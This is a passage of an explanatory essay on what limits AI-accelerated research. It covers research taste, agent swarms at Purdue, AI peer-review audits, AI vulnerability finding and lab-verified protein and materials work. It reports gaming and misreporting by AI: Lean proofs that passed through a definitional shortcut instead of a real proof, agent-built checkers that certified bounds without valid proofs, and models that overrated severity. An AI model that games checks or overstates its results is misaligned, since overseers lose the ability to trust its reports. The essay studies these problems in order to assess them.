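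People and agents probably crowd into topics for different reasons. Researchers move over several years towards something that has visibly succeeded, and some stay behind out of habit or conviction. Copies of a model favour the same topic from the start, before any work on it has succeeded. The two effects could reinforce each other, since agents learn from the literature that researchers narrow by crowding.

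### What could count as feedback

Models have improved fastest at tasks with a score, so they might get better at choosing projects in the same way if each choice were scored. In attempts so far, the results have depended heavily on what the score measures.

Expert preference is the most obvious candidate. Baig and colleagues tested five models on scoring instructions alone, then with examples of researchers' judgements added. The examples raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% and that of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 59% to 66%, but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. More examples might make a model better at predicting those ten researchers' judgements without teaching it anything about research.

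Experts' opinions of an idea also change once somebody has tried it. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Si and others in which experts at first rated models' ideas above human ones, but the gap narrowed after people carried the ideas out.

Citations supply far more data. Tong and colleagues, cited by Baig and colleagues, use them in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. The risk is that a model trained on citations learns what is popular. If Lu and colleagues are right, thousands of agents following such a model would speed up the narrowing of research that makes the next breakthrough harder.

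Experimental results are a better training signal. Baig and colleagues also cite *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, which measures predictions against them. An experiment can show, often within days, whether one training method beats another on a given test, and there is no obvious reason why a model couldn't learn to predict the result. Such predictions make up a good part of tactical taste. But every experiment needs an evaluation harness, so improving problem selection this way depends on the other scarce input.

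Strategic taste is harder to test. Of the TASTE researchers' disagreements, 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle these, but not the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. It may also take years to tell whether a question mattered.

Researchers also rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen the other project. Agents could change that, because they are cheap enough to run on both projects. Carrying out all 50 proposals in TASTE would cost $150,000 plus computing, at the $3,000 per paper that Kirgis and colleagues allowed their agents. But both papers those agents wrote were clear rejections. Until agents can reliably carry out a good idea, a project's failure will be weak evidence that it was a poor choice.

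## Agents given a field but no problem and no scorer

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 paper by Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University, reports an experiment in which agents chose their own problems and worked on them for weeks. In the tests of research taste, by contrast, models ranked other people's proposals or wrote proposals that nobody carried out. The paper reproduces examples of the prompts word for word, including their typing mistakes.

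### Make progress and don't stop

The procedure had three parts:

1. The researchers described a scope. The narrowest was one topic in quantum algorithms. The widest was the whole field of mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which covers optimization problems that combine yes-or-no choices with complicated formulas, as in the design of a chemical plant.
2. They gave the agents a folder of papers, which the agents had usually collected themselves, along with software and permission to install more.
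3. They asked for original, correct and useful contributions and told the agents to continue until interrupted. A publishable result was "a milestone, not a stopping point".

They supplied no scientific ideas and no scoring program, and unlike the people behind the zeta-function and Navier–Stokes runs, they did not name a target.

Most of the agents ran Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra in the ordinary Claude Code and Codex harnesses, all on one computer. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At per-token prices, the first four weeks of use would have cost more than $15,000.

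| Area | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 | 14 | 937 |
| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| Catalysis | 8 proposed laboratory programmes | none | 33 |

A potential paper is a group of related results that could be published together. The 45 in the table leave out results that the agents withdrew, judged too small or found in earlier work, so they don't give the total number of attempts, which a success rate would need.

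Most of the claimed advances are small. One draft concerns a system that exchanges heat with a reservoir. Textbook formulas assume an infinite reservoir, but earlier work had shown that for a system of size *N*, a reservoir of size about *N*² is enough. The draft claims that for certain systems with two phases, the threshold is about *N*^(3/2). Ignoring constants, that lowers the required size from 100 million to 1 million when *N* is 10,000. A few drafts claim more, such as disproving published conjectures.

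### Agents checking agents

Every result had to pass review by an agent with no memory of the work. When agents wrote a paper, five reviewers read each stage, and the cycle repeated until the reviewers found no major problem. The agents also used Lean to prove the main results of five of the 45 potential papers and some of the results in about a dozen more.

In one project, the agents wrote a program that certifies bounds on optimization problems (values that no solution can beat) and their own checker for its proofs. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents then found that the checker didn't enforce some necessary conditions and made small arithmetic errors. After repairs, only 188 of the earlier bounds passed, and a new run certified 203. The audit didn't show that any of the bounds were false, but about 30% of the original 269 had lacked a valid proof.

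### What people have checked

Gusev and Bernal Neira don't say what share of the output they have checked. They found no major scientific error in the part they read, and every error they know of had already been found by agents before a person looked. This is only weak evidence about the output they haven't read. They do not claim that all of the output is correct or new, or that they know what fraction is sound.

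They also had not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. They cite another research swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

At three days each, reviewing the 53 potential papers and laboratory programmes would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. The three-day figure is an assumption, which the researchers think is probably too low. At $400 a day, the review would cost $64,000, more than four times the list price of the first four weeks of computing.

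These agents found problems and built checks themselves. That counts against the strong form of the claim, which implies that agents with no problem and no scorer should produce little. Computing power limited how many candidate results they produced, since the runs spent most of their time waiting for subscription limits to reset. Human review limited how many of those results anyone could trust.

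The backlog is partly due to having only two reviewers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that started from nine suggested topics in AI and wrote 166 papers. Volunteers produced 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers in about three weeks. They found some strong work, but also narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems. Human review can therefore expand if enough qualified people volunteer.

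### Is review just a missing harness?

The strong form of the claim needs an evaluation harness that people can run many times with little effort. An expert has to spend days reviewing each new draft, so a defender of the strong form can't count human review as the harness these agents lacked.

The reply works better for the parts of review that software can do. Lean can check a proof, and a program can rerun a calculation. But the researchers list about 40% of the potential papers as unsuited to Lean, because they rest on numerical evidence or modelling assumptions, or need concepts that current formal libraries don't have. Even for the rest of the papers, someone still has to judge whether the result is new and useful. If AI reviewers could make those judgements reliably and cheaply, they would count as a harness, and the reply would be right.

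### Correct but unimportant

Another possible reply is that the agents chose poor problems, so much of their output may be correct but not worth reading. One project in the Purdue collection partly fits this. The agents found two faults in a posted analysis of a quantum algorithm and proved the correction in Lean, but its authors then told Gusev and Bernal Neira that they already knew of at least one error and were preparing a revision.

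If most of the output is like this, good problem selection was scarce. The drafts that settle published conjectures are better evidence of good choices, because other researchers already wanted the answers. The Purdue researchers have read part of the work, and their impression is that most of it is solid and of ordinary importance.

Judging importance first could shorten the review. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 53 items would finish in about nine hours. If five deserved a full check, those checks would take 15 more days, compared with 160 days for checking all 53. But a quick sort could easily discard the best results, since even the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed barely more often than chance before they discussed the proposals.

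### Briggs on adjudication and attention

In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks*, Briggs (2026) predicts a similar shift in quantitative social science. As research gets easier to produce, Briggs expects the main limits to be adjudication (deciding what to believe) and attention (deciding what to read or follow up).

Adjudicating a claim involves asking whether it is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly, and whether new data would give a similar result. Briggs expects AI to take over most of the work on the first two questions, because they depend mainly on existing information. The third requires somebody to collect new data. In political science, Briggs's own field, published significant effects are about three times as large as those found in replications.

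Agents could make this worse for a while, because they can quickly try many theories and analyses until one makes a convincing paper. A paper's existence also used to be good evidence that somebody thought the question was worth months of work, but it is much weaker evidence when an agent can write one in a day.

A proved theorem doesn't need new data, so most of the Purdue output should be easier to judge than social science. The Purdue output still created a backlog, which supports Briggs's prediction.

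Briggs expects much of the cheap research to be good, and therefore opposes treating it as spam. Instead, Briggs proposes an open store of papers, data and code from which different communities can build their own rankings. A ranking might identify the studies most worth replicating, or those that suit a particular reader's interests. This would spread the work of filtering, but each ranking would still need a reliable way to judge quality.

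### How many errors AI reviewers catch

AI already does some of this work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) cites a finding that AI generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript. The best AI systems now do much better on similar tests, though those tests use different papers and errors.

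Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested whether 12 AI reviewers could find them. The best caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Given the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models caught between 12% and 61% of the astrophysics errors.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to unaltered papers were clearly wrong. But of the leading systems' objections to mathematics, 30% were clearly wrong in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. These false alarms matter for the Purdue output, which is mostly mathematical, because a person may have to investigate each one.

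*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. The best system made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were correct, so a person would still have to sort through them.

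Reviewers do better when they can see how the work was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in AI-produced research. They were 54% accurate with the manuscript alone, hardly better than guessing, and 82% accurate with records of the work. The Purdue team released its agents' notes, code and review records, which should make an audit easier. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also reports that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated submissions in adversarial tests.

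AI reviewers can also raise points that matter to experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers often lacked specialist knowledge or lost track of material across long files, and the team recommends using them alongside human reviewers.

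*Sem-Detect* (2026) counted 0.03 to 0.17 false claims per AI review, depending on the model, and 0.32 per human review. One possible reason is that the AI reviews were more superficial.

These tests used older models than most of the Purdue runs, and newer ones may catch more errors. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested only whether the systems could catch planted errors, not whether they could judge novelty or significance, which is part of a reviewer's job too. Gusev and Bernal Neira need those judgments as well before they can decide what to publish.

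### Many reviewers, few independent opinions

Adding reviewers helps much less if they make the same mistakes. If *k* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors.

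Neither panel reviewed research, but the same problem could affect the five reviewers in the Purdue procedure. If each missed 30% of errors and their mistakes were independent, all five would miss an error 0.24% of the time. With a correlation of 0.391, they would be equivalent to about two independent reviewers, who would both miss it 9% of the time.

Litvak found that rerunning the same model caught no further errors, whereas combining different systems did. The Purdue researchers had models from the two companies check each other's work, but GPT-6 Astra did most of the research and most of the reviewing, so it could have missed some of its own characteristic mistakes.

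Gusev and Bernal Neira propose having experts check a random sample of the work that agents have approved and publish the error rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of approved papers contain a serious error, the experts would have to check about 60 papers and find no serious errors. At three days each, that is 180 days of work, more than reviewing the entire Purdue collection. But a collection of thousands of papers would need a sample only slightly larger, so the audit would save a lot of work.

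A field would have to repeat the audit whenever the models changed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. To finish an audit in that time, a field would need at least five experts working full time.

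## Finding software vulnerabilities faster than they are fixed

Experts are slow to review research papers, but in software security, a computer can often do the first check of a finding. Researchers in this field look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, for example, to read private data or take over a machine. Almost any large program contains flaws that nobody has noticed. Security is therefore a good test of what limits output when problems are plentiful and the first check is quick.

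Models have become very good at finding software vulnerabilities. In November 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that an AI agent had found an exploitable memory flaw in the database program SQLite, and said it believed this was the first public example of its kind. Language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

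### How a computer confirms a flaw

Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm. Suppose a program sets aside ten bytes of memory for a name and then writes twelve. The extra two bytes overwrite the memory that follows, and the program may crash or keep running with corrupted data. To catch errors that don't cause a crash, testers use a memory checker called an address sanitizer, which puts a forbidden zone around each block of memory and stops the program if it reads or writes there. Anyone with the input that caused the failure can reproduce it.

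In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described giving Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated computer, some open-source programs and standard analysis tools. They concentrated on memory errors because these are relatively easy to validate. Claude removed duplicate crashes and ranked the rest, and people then confirmed each flaw. The team found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities.

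One vulnerability was in CGIF, a library for handling GIF images, whose code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. Claude worked out from the compression algorithm that the output could be larger and overflow the space reserved for it. Even a test that ran every line of the library could have missed the flaw. Finding it required understanding the algorithm, but checking it was easy once Claude had made a file that triggered it.

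Models can also discard many of their own mistakes. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, said in a discussion reported by InfoQ (2026) that before a person sees the findings, a second round of models often tries to reproduce each one and drops those it cannot. This helps reduce the number of false alarms that people must sort from real flaws.

A crash is less useful for counting flaws, because one faulty line can cause many different crashes. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many of the reported findings were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

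### When nothing crashes

Suppose a website lets any logged-in user delete any other user's files. Nothing crashes, and a memory checker finds no errors, because the program is doing exactly what its code tells it to do. Somebody has to specify that users should be able to delete only their own files.

Models can also find flaws that don't cause crashes. The Next Web describes one in which exceptions written into a program contradicted its own rules for checking who was logging in. Traditional scanners missed it because they look for crashes, but a model can read the code and infer what the developer intended. This kind of finding is harder to confirm automatically because the developer may disagree with the inference.

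Judging whether a reported flaw is real is easier when everyone already accepts the rule the program breaks. For example, a cryptography library should clearly reject forged copies of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, found a flaw in one such library, wolfSSL, that would have let an attacker forge these certificates, and it built a working demonstration.

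About two-thirds of the CVE records (entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that Anthropic listed on its website in November were for memory errors. Much of the software it scans is written in languages where such errors are common, so we can't infer from this how many logic flaws the models missed. Carlini and colleagues chose to look for memory errors because they could confirm them, which is stronger evidence that the check shaped the results.

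### A hundred thousand records

The number of CVE records published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports counts of 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the website CVE.ICU, which counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks these figures, notes that more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which accounts for some of the longer-term growth.

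Software companies have seen the same surge in their own products. Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 vulnerability advisories, up from about 100 a month before June. Microsoft rated 85 of the flaws critical, and attackers had exploited one, according to figures from Cisco's security researchers cited in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

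VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4% of all vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed stable. The Next Web reports that the share was almost the same, 14 of 1,061, for vulnerabilities that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026.

Attackers are exploiting more flaws because the total is growing while the share they exploit stays stable. Exploited vulnerabilities rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026, according to Google's figures in Woollacott (2026), *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Only 1.4% of flaws are exploited, but finding the others may still have been useful, because developers may have fixed some before an attacker could use them. The low share makes ranking valuable. If somebody could pick out the 14 in every 1,000 that attackers will use, developers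 could fix those first.

### Anthropic's ledger and its critics

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and reports flaws to their maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after the code. The public figures from Anthropic (2026) for this work, as of 2 November, were:

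| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says that it and its partner firms have confirmed many flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report.

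Critics have focused on the last row. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the company's public ledger marked only 217 of nearly 38,000 candidates as fixed, and called this "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

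The figure of 217 fixed flaws is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the review with Anthropic's figures and found that the company counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix, but the ledger marks only 217 of them as "fixed". The number of fixes should also be compared with the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported, rather than with the 38,000, since maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. They had patched 12% of the reported findings.

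That is an improvement on May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported findings, or 6%, according to the figures in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. But over the same period, the number of unpatched findings rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers patched just over three a day on average. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, though they will dismiss some as harmless or mistaken.

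Garrity also takes the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The figures don't support this, because a "duplicate" in the ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Garrity's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), provides better evidence. It identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

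Garrity is right to question what Anthropic's accuracy rate means. The company says that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and gave priority to those that looked most serious. The rate also counts real bugs that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

Claude was much less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was than whether it was real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094. Garrity later looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

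### What maintainers have to decide

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program with billions of installations that transfers data over the internet. Many of the early AI-generated vulnerability reports he received described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. By October 2026, the reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy", he wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026).

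Accurate reports take longer to deal with because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that each one takes hours to days to assess, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. curl received about ten new reports a day for part of October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took four hours to assess, assessment alone would keep five people busy full time.

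In early November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they came with inputs or programs to reproduce the problems and, in many cases, suggested patches. By 14 November, the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

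A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but the maintainers must still decide whether an attacker could gain anything from the misbehavior. That depends on how people use the program and which inputs an outsider can control. OSS Scanner rated 44 of these findings low severity and one medium, so the ratings did not exaggerate the danger. Stenberg thought the service was worth joining because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl.

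To cope, the curl project has handled vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public since 26 October, so that anyone can help assess them. Maintainers usually discuss vulnerabilities in private until a fix is ready, so that attackers don't learn about them first. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so most of the work is now open to volunteers. The project is accepting a small security risk in exchange for more reviewers.

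### Repair and AI-written fixes

Some developers repair flaws much faster than others. In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and that some open-source maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Yet users of Claude Security, a product that finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its release. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic says the companies using Claude Security were faster mainly because they were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

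Checking reports before sending them may also help. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. It verifies every finding and includes evidence that maintainers can follow. The projects and flaws differ from Anthropic's, so the gap between 80% and 12% doesn't fairly measure the benefit. But KIberblick's result suggests that maintainers will fix most of the flaws reported to them if the reports are few and well supported.

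AI can write many of the patches. Anthropic's Claude Security generates one for each validated finding, and a person must approve it before it goes into use. Anthropic's disclosure policy is to include a candidate patch with a report when it has one, and to offer help finishing it.

A computer can partly check a patch by running the input that used to cause the crash, followed by the project's ordinary tests. But a patch that passes both might block only that one input and leave the underlying fault, or break a feature that the tests don't cover, so somebody who knows the program still has to read the patch. Stenberg has seen a steep rise in code changes written with AI, and he suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agents produced. In response, curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

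Money for model use won't directly close the gap between finding vulnerabilities and fixing them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund with $35 million in Claude credits. The credits can pay for more scanning, checking and patch writing, but not for a maintainer's time.

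Users must also install a patch before it protects them. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent had found. Attackers were exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure.

In open-source security, then, the binding constraint is the time of people who know a program well enough to decide which flaws matter and whether a fix is safe. New places to search or a better crash detector would do little to increase the number of repaired flaws. Anthropic is short of people to confirm its findings, but simply confirming and reporting more of them would lengthen the maintainers' queue. AI-written patches have eased the constraint most at companies that can assign staff to review them. For volunteer projects like curl, they save some of the work of writing a fix, which often took little time anyway.

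## Biology and materials, where the test is a physical experiment

A software maintainer needs hours or days to assess a reported flaw. In biology and materials science, checking a result often requires an experiment that takes weeks or years, and hiring more experts does not speed up physical processes such as cell growth.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study of how scientists use AI. It combined about 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's model Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists worked in the United States and Britain, and those who reported a net time saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's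 *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They spent most of that time on more research.

Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For a scientist who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters, so most of these scientists probably still save time overall.

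The longer delay comes afterwards. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. But according to Gamble, only about a quarter named experiments or data collection as their current bottleneck, though the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

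These are scientists' own impressions, and the team recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A backlog also grows whenever ideas arrive faster than scientists can test them, even if the ideas are bad. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half the respondents said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

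Usage records are consistent with the survey. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing, neither of which makes an experiment run faster, accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

When tests are slow, choosing what to test matters more. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two drugs, and the company's agent, Co-Scientist, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to show that the agent chooses better, and the company chose which example to report. The example does show how a better shortlist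 can partly make up for limited laboratory time.

### Claude's protein binders

Some biological tests are quick enough for an AI company to run a thousand of them. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports on the design of binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work this way.

Anthropic gave two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on protein design, access to the internet, and GPUs for running specialist programs. For each target, Claude worked as follows:

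1. It chose where on the target the binder should attach.
2. It used existing design models to generate shapes and the amino-acid sequences that should fold into them.
3. It ran co-folding models, which predict the structure of a protein together with whatever it binds, and revised the designs over several rounds.
4. It selected 30 designs for the laboratory.

People approved network requests and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific advice after the start. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

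| Setup | Design time | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets together | 48 hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | 48 hours | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours per target | 35.1% |
| Typical protein design campaign | | 10–15% |

Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. None of its 90 designs for the other target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, bound. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and the measurements were inconclusive.

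The comparison is rough because the typical rate is an overall figure from a public database of protein designs, whose targets may have differed in difficulty from Anthropic's. Most of Anthropic's targets were also standard benchmarks with a large literature. RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, allows a closer comparison because Adaptyv Bio had run a public competition on it. 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound RBX1, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs.

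In the terms of verifier's law, the laboratory test was scalable but slow, because the companies could test many designs in parallel but took weeks to return results. Testing 1,320 designs one after another, at three weeks each, would take 76 years. Claude therefore used the co-folding models to guide its search and the laboratory only to verify the result.

The experiment also counts against the strong form of the claim, because better generation more than doubled the yield of the same test. A researcher who could test 30 designs would get about four binders at a hit rate of 12.5% and ten or eleven at 35%.

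### How protein structure got an answer key

The co-folding models that steered Claude's search exist because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment could take months or years. In 1971, crystallographers founded the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began with seven structures. Journals later required researchers to deposit their structures there, and by 2020 it held about 170,000.

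An archive alone is a poor test, because anyone can adjust a method until it reproduces published answers. In 1994, the biologist John Moult and colleagues started a blind contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which takes place every two years:

1. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published.
2. The organizers release only the amino-acid sequences.
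3. Teams submit up to five predicted structures for each protein.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

The main score is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions when the two structures are lined up. A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% at the four distances scores 70. This gives partial credit for a roughly correct shape, which a pass-or-fail test would not.

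In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4. Scientists consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result. DeepMind trained the model on the Protein Data Bank, which also provided the basis for the test.

This is the strongest example of an evaluation making a discovery possible. Each experiment was slow, but once a laboratory had solved a structure, a computer could check any number of predictions against it, each within seconds. If each structure cost $100,000, the archive cost about $17 billion, which biologists spent mostly because they wanted the structures for their own work. The contest also prevented the kind of cheating that Wen and colleagues saw, because teams could submit only a few predictions and the answers were not yet public.

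Bisht and colleagues point out that people had formally stated the problem fifty years earlier and agreed on an unambiguous criterion. Other fields show a similar pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, not those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

But the contest ran for 26 years before AlphaFold 2. For about a decade up to 2016, the best scores on the hardest proteins barely improved, although the problem and the harness were both in place. The field still lacked a better method and the computing power and data to train it. The harness was necessary and let everyone recognise the solution at once, but for much of that time it was not the binding constraint.

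### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

Materials science has huge archives of predicted compounds but far fewer experimental results for them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots made predicted compounds and machine-learning tools planned the experiments and interpreted the results. The team reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, a 71% success rate, according to Chemistry World.

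The dispute that followed was about how A-Lab identified its products, which it did by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms repeat, so each structure has a characteristic pattern of peaks. Suppose a crystal contains equal amounts of two metals, A and B. Its atoms can be ordered, alternating A B A B, or disordered, with A and B occupying the same positions at random. The main peaks can be almost the same in both versions, though the ordered one adds some weaker peaks. Software that compares the pattern only with the ordered structure can therefore find a good match even when the sample is disordered.

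In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. About two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and scientists had already reported most of the others.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the diffraction data, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. The team later analyzed the patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, called four inconclusive, and removed another compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which makes the success rate 36 out of 57,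 or 63%. They also explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

The corrected count still includes partly disordered versions of a target, which the critics would call different materials, so both sides can be right under their own definitions. An agreed definition of success and a thorough literature search beforehand would have prevented much of the dispute, which more robots would not have settled.

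AI can speed up simpler readings of instruments. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw files for one compound, and within 25 minutes the model reported a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report took four days, mostly because the laboratory had other work. But this was a routine sample that nobody disputed, so it is weak evidence about cases like A-Lab's.

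### What self-driving laboratories report now

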